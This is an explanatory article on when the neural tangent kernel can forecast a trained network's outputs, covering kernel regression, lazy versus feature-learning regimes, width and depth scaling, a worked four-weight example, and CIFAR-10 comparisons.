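# When a neural tangent kernel can forecast a trained network's outputs, and when feature learning defeats it

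## What is a tangent kernel, and what is it supposed to forecast?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as an image given as a list of pixel values, and returns an output f(x) that also depends on the weights, written together as θ. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the outputs on a set of labelled examples are close to the labels. Because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights, nobody can in general work out on paper what the trained network will output on an input outside that set without training it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) found an exception in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They showed that as the layers of a network grow very wide, its training turns into kernel regression, a much older and simpler method whose answer has a formula. The kernel in that regression is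 called the tangent kernel.

To define it, take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a network that outputs a single number. The squared loss adds up the squared errors:

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent computes how L would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

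The same calculus applies to the output itself. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the output on x rises as that weight rises. Two inputs have two such lists. The tangent kernel is their inner product (multiply entry by entry, then add):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A large positive value means the two outputs depend on the weights in much the same way, so a training step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. If the value is zero, a small step on x′ doesn't change the output on x. The kernel describes changes in outputs, so two images can have identical outputs even when the kernel between them is zero.

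For a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient is just x, and the kernel is x · x′ whatever the weights are. A network with one hidden layer already behaves differently. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, works through the case f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), with N hidden units and a nonlinear function σ whose slope is σ′. The kernel comes out as

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σⱼ [ σ(wⱼ · x) σ(wⱼ · x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ · x) σ′(wⱼ · x′) (x · x′) ]

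The first term comes from the output weights aⱼ and the second from the input weights wⱼ. The kernel depends on both, so it can change whenever training changes them, and this causes most of the problems with kernel forecasts.

### From weight steps to outputs

Let the steps be so small that training runs continuously in time t. The weights then move at the rate

dθ/dt = −η ∇L = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ)

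Each training example pulls the weights along its own gradient, with a strength proportional to the error that remains on it. Now take any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set. By the chain rule its output moves at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, and substituting the line above gives

df(x)/dt = η Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Kₜ is the kernel computed from the weights at time t. The equation is exact at any width, and its only idealization is continuous time. (Halverson averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which puts a factor of 1/n in front and only rescales time.) But the equation can't be used on its own to forecast the network's outputs, because computing Kₜ requires the weights at time t, and finding those requires training the network.

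Suppose, then, that Kₜ keeps one value K throughout, as Jacot and colleagues proved for layers of infinite width. The errors on the training set now obey a linear differential equation and decay exponentially. Integrating to the end of training gives the kernel regression formula:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. X stands for the training inputs, y for the column of their labels, and f₀(X) for the untrained network's outputs on those inputs, so y − f₀(X) lists the errors that training has to remove. K is the n × n table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. Its inverse K⁻¹ turns the errors into one coefficient per training example and accounts for overlap, so that two near-identical images share a correction instead of each contributing it in full. The column k(x) holds the kernel values between the new input and each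 training input, and multiplying by k(x)ᵀ (the ᵀ turns the column into a row) gives a sum of the coefficients weighted by those values. The final step adds f₀(x), the untrained network's output on the new input.

With a single training example, the formula becomes f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)] (y₁ − f₀(x₁)). Suppose the untrained network outputs 0.2 on x₁ and the label is 1, so the error is 0.8. If K(x₁, x₁) is 2 and K(x, x₁) is 1, an initial output of −0.1 on x rises by half the error, to 0.3. The output on x₁ rises by the full error and equals the label, as it does for every training input in the general case, provided that K has an inverse.

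*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists four assumptions behind the equivalence: special scaling factors in the network, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time, and weights that hardly leave their starting values. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for any stopping time, in which K⁻¹ becomes K⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt)), with I the identity matrix. It also shows that the result holds under ordinary weight scaling and with step sizes below a threshold. The assumption that weights hardly move is the most restrictive, because it keeps the kernel fixed.

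Many papers drop the f₀ terms and use the shorter formula k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, which changes what the formula forecasts. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, derive it by assuming that the network's initial output is zero. Halverson derives it by averaging over random starts, and states that the result is the mean prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks. Any single network differs from that mean because its initial outputs are random, and their spread does not vanish as the width grows. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also leave out the initial output, and note that their model is therefore not the linearization of the network. In Google's library for such calculations, *Source code for neural_tangents._src.predict* (2019) treats the initial outputs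 on the training set as zero unless the user supplies them.

### Several objects under one name

The literature uses "neural tangent kernel", or NTK, for more than one thing. One is the initial kernel, which is the tangent kernel of a finite network at its random starting weights. Lee and colleagues call it the empirical kernel. A new random seed gives a new initial kernel, though the differences are small in a wide network. In the formula for one hidden layer, K is an average over N units with independently drawn weights, so it varies less from seed to seed as N grows.

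They converge to the infinite-width kernel, which contains no randomness (Lee and colleagues call it the "analytic" kernel). For the fully connected networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, it depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and you can compute it layer by layer without building a network. Arora and colleagues worked out an exact algorithm to compute it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.

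The after kernel, named by Long (2021) in *Properties of the After Kernel*, uses the same gradients, evaluated at the trained weights. The derivation above does not justify using it in the regression formula, because that derivation held K constant throughout training and the after kernel is only K's final value. If it works well there, that is an empirical finding that needs its own explanation. The path kernel accumulates the tangent kernel over the whole of training, so it includes the changes in K and does not require K to be constant.

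The linearized network is a model in its own right, and it has a kernel. It replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

This function is linear in the weights but can still be nonlinear in x. Its gradient with respect to the weights never changes, so its tangent kernel stays equal to the initial kernel, and continuous gradient descent on squared loss converges exactly to the regression formula, including the f₀ terms. The linearized network and the initial kernel therefore give the same forecast under squared loss. The linearized network is useful in practice because one can also train it directly, in small batches or with a different loss, where no closed formula exists. Lee and colleagues did this on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification.

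### What a forecast can be right about

The hardest thing to forecast is the network's output on a single input. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019 on a two-class task drawn from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images and compared its outputs on individual images, step by step, with those the kernel predicted. The outputs agreed closely, and the initial kernel's predictions were more accurate than the infinite-width kernel's, as expected for a finite network.

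Matching a network's average test error is a much weaker requirement than forecasting its individual outputs. Arora and colleagues reported in 2019 that regression with the infinite-width kernel of an 11-layer convolutional network classified 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about 6 points below the corresponding finite network. Those accuracies are close, but classifiers with 77% and 83% accuracy could disagree on anywhere from 6% to 40% of the images, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The accuracies therefore don't show whether the kernel can predict what the network does with a given image. A kernel can also forecast the class well without forecasting the output well, because when the sign decides the class, outputs of 0.3 and 0.9 give the same class.

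A kernel may also forecast which tasks are easy or hard. The table K has n eigenvectors, which are patterns of labels across the training set that training fits independently. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt). In a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found a first eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108, so gradient descent with that kernel would fit the first pattern (nearly a constant) about forty times faster than the second. A task should therefore be easy if its labels follow the patterns with large eigenvalues, and hard if they follow those with small ones. Target alignment is a normalized measure of how well the labels match the patterns with large eigenvalues. The mathematics covers only how fast the kernel fits the training set. Using it to rank tasks by test error, or by the number of examples they need, requires assuming that the same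 tasks are easy for the finite network and the kernel. The ranking can be correct even if every predicted error is wrong, as when the kernel's error is twice the network's on each of ten tasks.

The scaling exponent β describes how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. The error is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, so a larger β means that extra data helps more. In 2022, Vyas and colleagues measured β on synthetic pictures of dogs and horses. It was 0.307 for a convolutional network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for its initial kernel. At those rates, ten times the data cuts the network's error to about 49% of its previous value, but the infinite-width kernel's only to about 61%. A kernel that matches the network at one training set size will therefore fall behind as data is added. Vyas and colleagues distrust comparisons at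 a single size because the ranking of two methods can change with the amount of data. Their result is compatible with the 77% of Arora and colleagues, since a kernel can come within a few points of a network at 50,000 images and still have a different exponent.

A kernel that matched the trained network's output on every input, for every task and training set size, would also predict the error, the ranking and the exponent correctly. No experiment has come close to showing such a match. Lee and colleagues observed that the gap between a network and its linearization grows with the number of training examples, so close agreement at 256 images is weak evidence about the exponent, which depends on what happens as that number grows.

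### Forecasts made before training and fits made after it

A prospective forecast uses only what is known before the network trains, while a retrospective fit reconstructs the outputs using the trained weights or a record of the training. The regression formula looks the same in both cases, and the Google function accepts any table of kernel values the user passes, so the two differ only in where the kernel came from.

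| Object | What it takes to compute it | What an output on a new input takes besides | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width kernel | Architecture, variance of the initial weights, inputs | Training labels; initial outputs, if the forecast is for one particular network | Prospective |
| Initial kernel | Architecture, the actual starting weights, inputs | Training labels, initial outputs | Prospective |
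| Linearized network | Architecture, the actual starting weights, inputs | Training labels | Prospective |
| After kernel | Architecture, trained weights, inputs | Training labels, a second time | Retrospective |
| Path kernel | Architecture, weights throughout training, inputs | Training labels, initial outputs | Retrospective |

The two kernels differ most in how they depend on the labels. A prospective forecast uses the labels once, in the regression formula, and the initial kernel doesn't depend on them. If we relabeled the same photographs from "cat or dog" to "indoors or outdoors", the initial kernel would stay the same, but the after kernel would change because it is computed from weights trained on the labels. Long's procedure uses the labels twice. He trained networks on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, extracted the after kernel, and then fitted a separate classifier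 with that kernel on the same training data. A low test error from that classifier is informative about the features the network has learned, but it couldn't have been used to forecast how the network would turn out, since the after kernel is only available once training is done.

Some designs fall between a retrospective fit and a forecast. Vyas and colleagues also trained a network on a fixed number of examples, took its after kernel, and measured how regression with that kernel improved with more data. This is a retrospective fit for the network they had already trained, but a forecast for a network trained on the larger set. The forecast requires one short training run.

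## When does the kernel stay fixed during training?

The kernel regression formula assumes that K stays constant while training changes the weights used to compute it. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that this assumption holds exactly only for models whose output is linear in the weights, such as the linearized network. The output of a network with a hidden layer isn't linear in its weights, so its kernel can at best be nearly constant over the region that training passes through. Whether it is depends on how far the weights move and how fast the gradients change along the way.

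### Why width freezes the kernel

Liu and colleagues use a small model to show the mechanism. The input x is a single number, the N hidden units have output weights vⱼ fixed at +1 or −1, and only the input weights wⱼ train:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ x)

The gradient entry for wⱼ is (1/√N) vⱼ σ′(wⱼ x) x, so its size is about 1/√N. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient entry, by about 1/√N. That movement contributes about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N to the output. Each weight moves in the direction that raises the output, so the N contributions have the same sign and add up to about 1.

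The slope σ′(wⱼ x) depends on a single weight, wⱼ, so it changes by about 1/√N. With 10,000 hidden units, each weight changes by roughly 0.01 and each slope by roughly 1%, yet the output changes by 1. With 100 units, the slopes change by roughly 10%. The kernel is an average of products of these slopes, so its relative change is of the same order or smaller.

Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the same thing happens in fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers grow wide, the kernel stays at its infinite-width value throughout any fixed stretch of training time, provided the total error signal over that time stays bounded. It stays bounded under squared loss because the errors only shrink. The proof requires a factor of 1/√N in front of each layer's weights and a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative. The second condition excludes the popular ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0),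 although Jacot and colleagues thought this condition was not strictly necessary.

Their theorem describes the infinite-width limit but doesn't give a rate of convergence. Lee and colleagues proved one in 2019. Suppose the layers all have width N, the step size is below their threshold, and the infinite-width kernel's table K has an inverse. Then, as N grows, the largest change in the kernel over training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, and so does the largest gap between the outputs of the network and its linearization on a given input. Quadrupling the width therefore halves both bounds. The constant factor depends on the task, so the theorem doesn't give a width that is sufficient for every training set.

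Liu and colleagues argue that although each weight in a wide network hardly moves, the weights together move a distance that doesn't shrink with width. They are objecting to the many papers that explain the fixed kernel by saying that the weights hardly move. If N weights each move by 1/√N, the total distance is √(N × 1/N) = 1 at any width. It can't be much shorter, because when the gradient has length G, the weights must move at least 1/G to change the output by 1.

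In their account, the curvature shrinks as the network widens. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to every pair of weights, and its spectral norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance the weights move. If the norm stays below ε within distance R of the initial weights, the kernel changes by at most the order of εR. In the small model, the Hessian is diagonal, with entries of size about 1/√N, and its norm is the size of the largest entry. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of N terms of size about 1/N, so it stays near 1. The norm shrinks because it depends only on the most influential unit, and no single unit in a wide layer has much influence, whereas the gradient combines the influence of all units. Liu and colleagues extend the result to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, where the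 narrowest hidden layer determines the bound.

Some wide networks fall outside this result. If a nonlinear function φ acts on the final output, K(x, x) is multiplied by φ′(f(x))², and training must change f(x) substantially to fit the label. For example, a sigmoid, which squashes outputs into the range from 0 to 1, has a slope of 0.25 where its output is 0.5 and 0.09 where its output is 0.9. Moving a training example's output from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts its K(x, x) to about 13% of the starting value, however wide the network is. The quantity inside the sigmoid still has a fixed kernel, so a forecaster can train its linearization and treat the sigmoid as part of the loss. A narrow layer in the middle of the network is harder to handle. Liu and colleagues show that such a bottleneck generally destroys the near-linearity even if the layer itself is linear, and redefining the loss doesn't restore it.

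Gradient descent provably fits some wide networks to their training data even though the kernel changes throughout training. Zero training error is therefore no evidence that the kernel stayed fixed.

### Output scale and the laziness criterion

A network can also have a nearly fixed kernel without being wide. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) take any smooth model, with any number of weights, whose initial output is zero, and multiply its output by a large number γ. To raise the scaled output by 1, the original output only has to change by 1/γ. The weights therefore move a distance of only about 1/γ, so the gradients barely change.

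Chizat and colleagues named this behaviour lazy training. In the lazy regime, the tangent kernel barely changes and the network behaves like its linearization. In the feature-learning or rich regime, by contrast, the kernel changes substantially in response to the data.

They also derived a criterion for laziness by comparing two effects of a single training step. Write h for the list of outputs on the training set, Dh for its first derivatives with respect to the weights, D²h for its second derivatives, and double bars for the size of each. A step of size η lowers the loss L by a fraction η‖∇L‖²/L. It also moves the weights by η‖∇L‖, which changes Dh by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖ · ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before Dh has changed much, so the second fraction has to be much smaller than the first. For squared loss, ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖Dh‖ · ‖h − y‖, and the condition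 becomes

κ = ‖h₀ − y‖ · ‖D²h₀‖ / ‖Dh₀‖² ≪ 1

where the subscript 0 marks values at the starting weights. All of these are available before training, so κ is a prospective test. It works in one direction only: a small κ guarantees laziness, but Chizat and colleagues note that training can be lazy even when κ is large.

Multiplying the output by γ multiplies D²h by γ and ‖Dh‖² by γ², so κ falls as 1/γ, as long as the initial output stays bounded. Larger starting weights can have the same effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying every starting weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this by training two-layer ReLU networks on labels generated by a network with three hidden units. The trained units turned towards the directions of those three when the starting weights were small, but moved only slightly while fitting the same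 data when the starting weights were large. Test error in 100 dimensions was worse with the large starting weights.

The criterion covers width too. For a two-layer network that adds up N randomly initialized units and multiplies the sum by a(N), κ is on average at most of the order of

1/√N + 1/(N · a(N))

With a(N) = 1/√N, as in the model of Jacot and colleagues, both terms vanish as the network widens. If a(N) = 1/N instead, the second term equals 1 at every width, so there is no guarantee that the kernel stays fixed. This scaling gives the mean-field limit, in which the hidden units still move during training no matter how many there are.

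Liu and colleagues dispute part of this explanation, though not the criterion itself. Multiplying the output by γ is equivalent to dividing the labels by γ, so the scaling works by making the initial error ‖h₀ − y‖ small compared with the scale of the model. In the setting of Jacot and colleagues, the initial error keeps its ordinary size, and κ is small because ‖D²h₀‖/‖Dh₀‖² is small. The difference matters for forecasts because output scaling only works if the initial output is close to zero. A wide network can be lazy with any ordinary initial output, and the forecast then has to include that output.

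### A worked example with four weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model small enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

With a two-dimensional input, the model has four weights: u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂. It is linear in the input x, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², but quadratic in its weights. All four weights start at α, so the initial output is zero on every input. We train the model on the single input (2, 1) with label 1, then evaluate it on (1, −2), which is orthogonal to the training input.

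The gradient entries are 2uᵢxᵢ and −2vᵢxᵢ, which gives the kernel

K(x, x′) = 4 Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) xᵢ x′ᵢ

At the start of training, the kernel equals 8α² (x · x′). Here x · x′ = 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0, so the initial kernel forecasts an output of 0 on the test input for every α.

In actual training, uᵢ grows at a relative rate proportional to xᵢ times the remaining error, and vᵢ shrinks at the same relative rate. Their product therefore stays at α². Writing s for four times the learning rate multiplied by the error accumulated over training, uᵢ = α e^(s xᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α e^(−s xᵢ/2). The learned coefficients are

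βᵢ = α² (e^(s xᵢ) − e^(−s xᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(s xᵢ)

Training ends when the model fits the label, 2β₁ + β₂ = 1, which determines s. For α² = 0.05, s ≈ 1.087, with β₁ ≈ 0.4343 and β₂ ≈ 0.1315. The output on the test input is β₁ − 2β₂ ≈ 0.171.

The after kernel uses the final weights, for which uᵢ² + vᵢ² = 2α² cosh(s xᵢ). This sum is about 0.4456 for the first coordinate and 0.1652 for the second. The kernel is then about 2.24 between the test and training inputs and about 7.79 between the training input and itself. Regression with the after kernel therefore gives 2.24/7.79 ≈ 0.288.

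For the laziness criterion κ, the initial error is 1, the largest second derivative on the training input is 4, and the squared gradient length is 8α² × 5 = 40α², so κ = (1 × 4)/(40α²) = 1/(10α²).

| α² | κ | Initial kernel | Trained network | After kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.288 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0.445 | 0.472 |
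| Approaching 0 | Without bound | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When α is large, a small relative change in the weights is enough to fit the label, and the coefficients end up proportional to the training input, at (0.4, 0.2). When α is small, the weights have to grow to many times their initial size. The first coordinate's exponential growth rate is twice the second's because its input value is twice as large, so it accounts for nearly all of the fit and the coefficients end up close to (0.5, 0). Woodworth and colleagues proved the general rule for this model. Of all the coefficients that fit the training data, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares when α is very large, and those with the smallest sum of absolute values when α is very small.

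Every model in the table fits the training example perfectly, so they all have the same training error. However, κ can be used to anticipate the initial kernel's error. It is 0.1 in the row where the initial kernel is nearly right and 2 in the row where it misses by 0.171. Between these values of κ, the after kernel overshoots the network's output.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that a moderately large α is enough to bring the model close to the lazy solution, but α must be exponentially small to bring it close to the rich one. Even at α² = 0.001, the output is about 11% short of 0.5.

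### Where the two regimes meet

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied output scale and width together to find the boundary between feature and lazy training. They subtracted each network's initial output and multiplied the remainder by γ. Their networks had three hidden layers and the same factors of 1/√N that Jacot and colleagues use, where N is the width, so γ = 1 corresponds to the original kernel setting and γ = 1/√N to mean-field scaling. They trained the networks on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, which are small greyscale pictures of clothes, to sort such images into two groups. They varied γ over eleven orders of magnitude and trained 10 to 20 networks from different random starts at each setting.

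Networks of different widths left the lazy regime at different values of γ. When Geiger and colleagues plotted the rescaled test error against γ√N instead of γ, the curves coincided. The boundary therefore lies at γ proportional to 1/√N, so a network 100 times wider stays lazy down to a γ ten times smaller. Once γ√N reached about 1,000, the test error matched that of a network whose kernel they had frozen at its initial value. With γ = 1, reaching that value would require a million units per layer. The change is gradual, though, and a narrower network can still be close to its linearization on a small task, as Lee and colleagues found with 2,048 units and 256 images.

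Geiger and colleagues also found that training in the feature-learning regime is still approximately linear up to a time proportional to γ√N, so the initial kernel can predict the early part of training well and the end badly. In both regimes, the variation in trained outputs between random initializations fell as 1/√N. A wide network whose kernel changes during training can therefore have very reproducible outputs that regression with the initial kernel still predicts incorrectly.

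### Wide networks that keep learning features

Geiger and colleagues changed one scale factor, while Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, analyzed every choice in a large family of scalings. Each layer has its own power of N multiplying its weights and another setting their initial spread, and the learning rate also scales as a power of N. Yang and Hu exclude the choices under which activations or outputs blow up as N grows, and those under which the network's function never changes. For the rest, the outcome depends on an exponent r, defined so that the activations of the last hidden layer change during training by an amount proportional to N^(−r).

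If r = 0, these activations still change in an infinitely wide network, and the network learns features. If r > 0, the change vanishes and the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu proved that no third kind of limit exists in the family. This required proof because they define the kernel regime by how the output evolves and feature learning by how the activations evolve. The theorem rules out plausible intermediate cases, such as a limit in which the network follows its second-order Taylor expansion.

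The first training step of a network with one hidden layer shows where r comes from. The error signal reaches a hidden unit through that unit's output weight, so the unit's activation changes in proportion to that weight. In the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, the output weight has an effective size of 1/√N, so the activation changes by about 1/√N and r = ½. In mean-field scaling, the output weight is smaller, about 1/N, but the step on the input weights is effectively N times larger. These two factors cancel, so the change in activation doesn't depend on width and r = 0.

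The result also covers standard scaling, the default in PyTorch, where the learning rate has to fall as 1/N to keep the outputs from blowing up. That learning rate gives r = ½, so a network with default settings tends towards kernel regression as it widens, even though networks of ordinary width with the same settings do learn features. Yang and Hu proposed an alternative, the maximal update parametrization or μP, in which a learning rate independent of width is stable and every layer learns as much as it can without blowing up. In their 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/N under standard scaling and stayed constant under μP, as predicted.

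Whether widening a network makes it easier to forecast with a kernel therefore depends on the scaling. Under standard scaling, with the learning rate reduced as width grows, a wider network is closer to kernel regression. Under μP, it approaches a different limit, in which the kernel changes during training. In that limit, the initial output is zero and the trained output doesn't depend on the random seed. The theorem assumes that the number of training steps doesn't grow with width and that the nonlinearity is tanh or a smooth version of ReLU.

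### Learning rate and optimizer

The equations for a fixed kernel treat training as continuous, but real training takes discrete steps. With a fixed kernel and step size η, each step multiplies the error along a label pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if ηλ is below 2 and grows if it is above 2.

If the error grows, the kernel can't stay fixed for long. When ηλ = 2.5, for example, the error grows by half at every step. The weights move further each time, and once their total distance reaches about √N, a curvature of 1/√N is enough to change the gradients substantially. That takes about 11 steps for N = 10,000 and about 17 for N = 1,000,000. Extra width hardly postpones the change, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N. Yang and Hu cite an earlier toy model in which a large learning rate moves a network out of the kernel regime on this timescale.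 That result doesn't contradict their theorem, in which the number of steps stays fixed as N grows.

If training settles at a learning rate η for which the initial kernel's largest eigenvalue is above 2/η, that eigenvalue must have fallen below 2/η during training, so the kernel must have changed. A forecaster can compute the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel before training and check whether η is below 2 divided by that eigenvalue. Learning rates are directly comparable only between networks that use the same scaling. For example, Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0, which in their scaling behaves like 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100.

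The optimizer also matters. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's division to these optimizers and again finds two kinds of limit, one with feature learning and one without. The limit without feature learning is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime, called the operator regime. The regression formula requires the output to respond linearly to the errors, so it doesn't carry over to Adam unchanged, even when the features stay fixed.

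The recent review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) still describes whether a very wide network is lazy or rich as depending jointly on the same three quantities: initialization scale, learning rate and width.

### Depth

The theorems about width hold the number of layers constant while N grows, and their constants depend on that number. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the curvature whose leading term grows as L³ · c^(2L), where L is the number of layers and c limits how much a layer can stretch differences between its inputs. With c = 1.1 and 50 layers, c^(2L) is about 14,000. The real curvature may be far smaller than this upper bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a width sufficient for a shallow network is sufficient for a deep one.

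Deeper networks also leave the lazy regime faster. Woodworth and colleagues solved deeper versions of the four-weight model and found that the transition to the rich solution comes sooner as depth increases. Geiger and colleagues found that, in the feature-learning regime, the total change in the kernel scales as (γ√N)^(−a), where a is below 2 but approaches it as networks get deeper. In a very deep network, reducing γ√N tenfold would therefore increase the kernel's movement almost a hundredfold.

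*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) summarizes earlier work by Hanin and Nica and by Seleznova and Kutyniok, who found that when a network is deep relative to its width, the initial kernel varies between random seeds by more than its average value. The infinite-width kernel is then a poor substitute for any particular network's kernel, even before training begins.

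If the width is far larger than the depth, these fluctuations disappear and the kernel stays fixed, but its forecast becomes useless as the depth grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues consider ReLU networks with inputs of length 1 and rescale the infinite-width kernel so that K(x, x) = 1. As the depth grows, K(x, x′) tends to ¼ for every pair of different inputs. Putting these values into the regression formula, without the initial output, gives the same forecast for every new input, which is the sum of the n training labels divided by n + 3. With 60 labels of +1 and 40 of −1, the forecast is 20/103, or about 0.19. They show that limiting the depth in proportion to the amount of data, and stopping training early, preserves some ability to distinguish between inputs.

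### Do lazy networks have features?

St-Arnaud and colleagues also challenge the common claim that a network in the lazy regime learns no features. They accept that training barely changes each hidden unit's activation, but point out that the change in a whole layer does not vanish. They prove that the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations on two inputs varies during training, even as that layer becomes infinitely wide. Jacot and colleagues made a similar remark in 2018, noting that the collective change in the units allows the lower layers to learn.

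This is compatible with Yang and Hu's proof that the inner product stays constant when r > 0, because the two groups measure different quantities. Yang and Hu divide the inner product by N, and St-Arnaud and colleagues do not. If the activations of 10,000 units each move by 0.01, the squared changes add up to 1, which is a real change. But the inner product of the layer's activations with themselves was about 10,000 to begin with, so the relative change is one part in 10,000, and it keeps shrinking as the layer widens.

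So the dispute is about the word "feature" and doesn't affect the mathematics of the fixed kernel. St-Arnaud and colleagues even use the kernel's constancy in their own proof. The version divided by N is the relevant one for forecasting, because the hidden activations enter the tangent kernel in that form. It is also the relevant one for reusing a trained hidden layer by fitting a new linear output on top of it. Yang and Hu show that in the kernel limit such a layer is no better than an untrained one.

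Yang and Hu's theorem covers networks of any depth with tanh or smoothed ReLU activations. St-Arnaud and colleagues misdescribe this work when they write that its conclusions depend on identity activations (no nonlinearity), though this is true of Yang and Hu's demonstration on word embeddings. Yang and Hu use a purely linear network as their example of where the division into two regimes can fail.

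St-Arnaud and colleagues support their argument by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text data. The total change in the last hidden layer was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000, while the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138. In the lazy limit, the total should level off as the width grows, and the changes in single units should shrink by a factor of about 1.7 when the width triples. Both increased instead, so these networks may not have been in the lazy regime.

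## How well does the initial kernel forecast networks used in practice?

Networks used in practice have finite width and ordinary learning rates, and they usually train on far more examples than any layer has units. The theorems about fixed kernels don't cover that combination, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The main comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and use small images. The initial kernel and its infinite-width limit often miss a network's accuracy by several percentage points and underestimate how much it gains from extra data. They are better at forecasting which tasks will be hard for the network.

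### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Arora and colleagues compared networks of five depths with their infinite-width kernels. The 11-layer network beat its kernel by about 6 points of accuracy, but the kernels did better than the shallow networks. Arora and colleagues also proved that a wide enough, fully trained network gives nearly the same output as its kernel on a new input, so the networks in the comparison evidently weren't wide enough. In a network that is too narrow, the kernel at the random start can differ from its infinite-width value, or training can change the kernel, and one pair of accuracies isn't enough to separate these causes.

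In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues began with training that stays close to the theory, using squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. They then varied these choices, separately and in combination, to isolate their effects. The team overlaps with the one that proved the 2019 convergence rate. They used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units and a convolutional network with eight layers of 512 channels. Before its output layer, the convolutional network either flattened its last feature maps into one long list or averaged each map over the whole image, which is called pooling.

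The table gives their CIFAR-10 test accuracies, in per cent, for networks with the kernel theory's 1/√N scale factors. For the "centred" column, the team subtracted the network's initial outputs throughout training.

| Architecture | Network | Centred network | Infinite-width tangent kernel | Gaussian-process kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
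| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6 | 81.7 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The kernel is more accurate than the first two networks and less accurate than the third. Its forecast is wrong in all three rows, and in the first it must disagree with the network on at least 12% of the test images. The comparison slightly favors the kernels as classifiers, because the team tuned a regularization term for them on held-out images and used no equivalent for the basic networks. They found that this term acts much like stopping training early.

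Random variation between seeds explains most of the fully connected network's accuracy deficit relative to the kernel, since the infinite-width kernel forecasts the mean output over seeds. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks trained from different initializations, the average matched the kernel's accuracy. The kernel therefore predicts the average's accuracy much better than any single network's. Averaging took the pooled convolutional network well above the best kernel, so randomness can't explain why this network beats its kernel.

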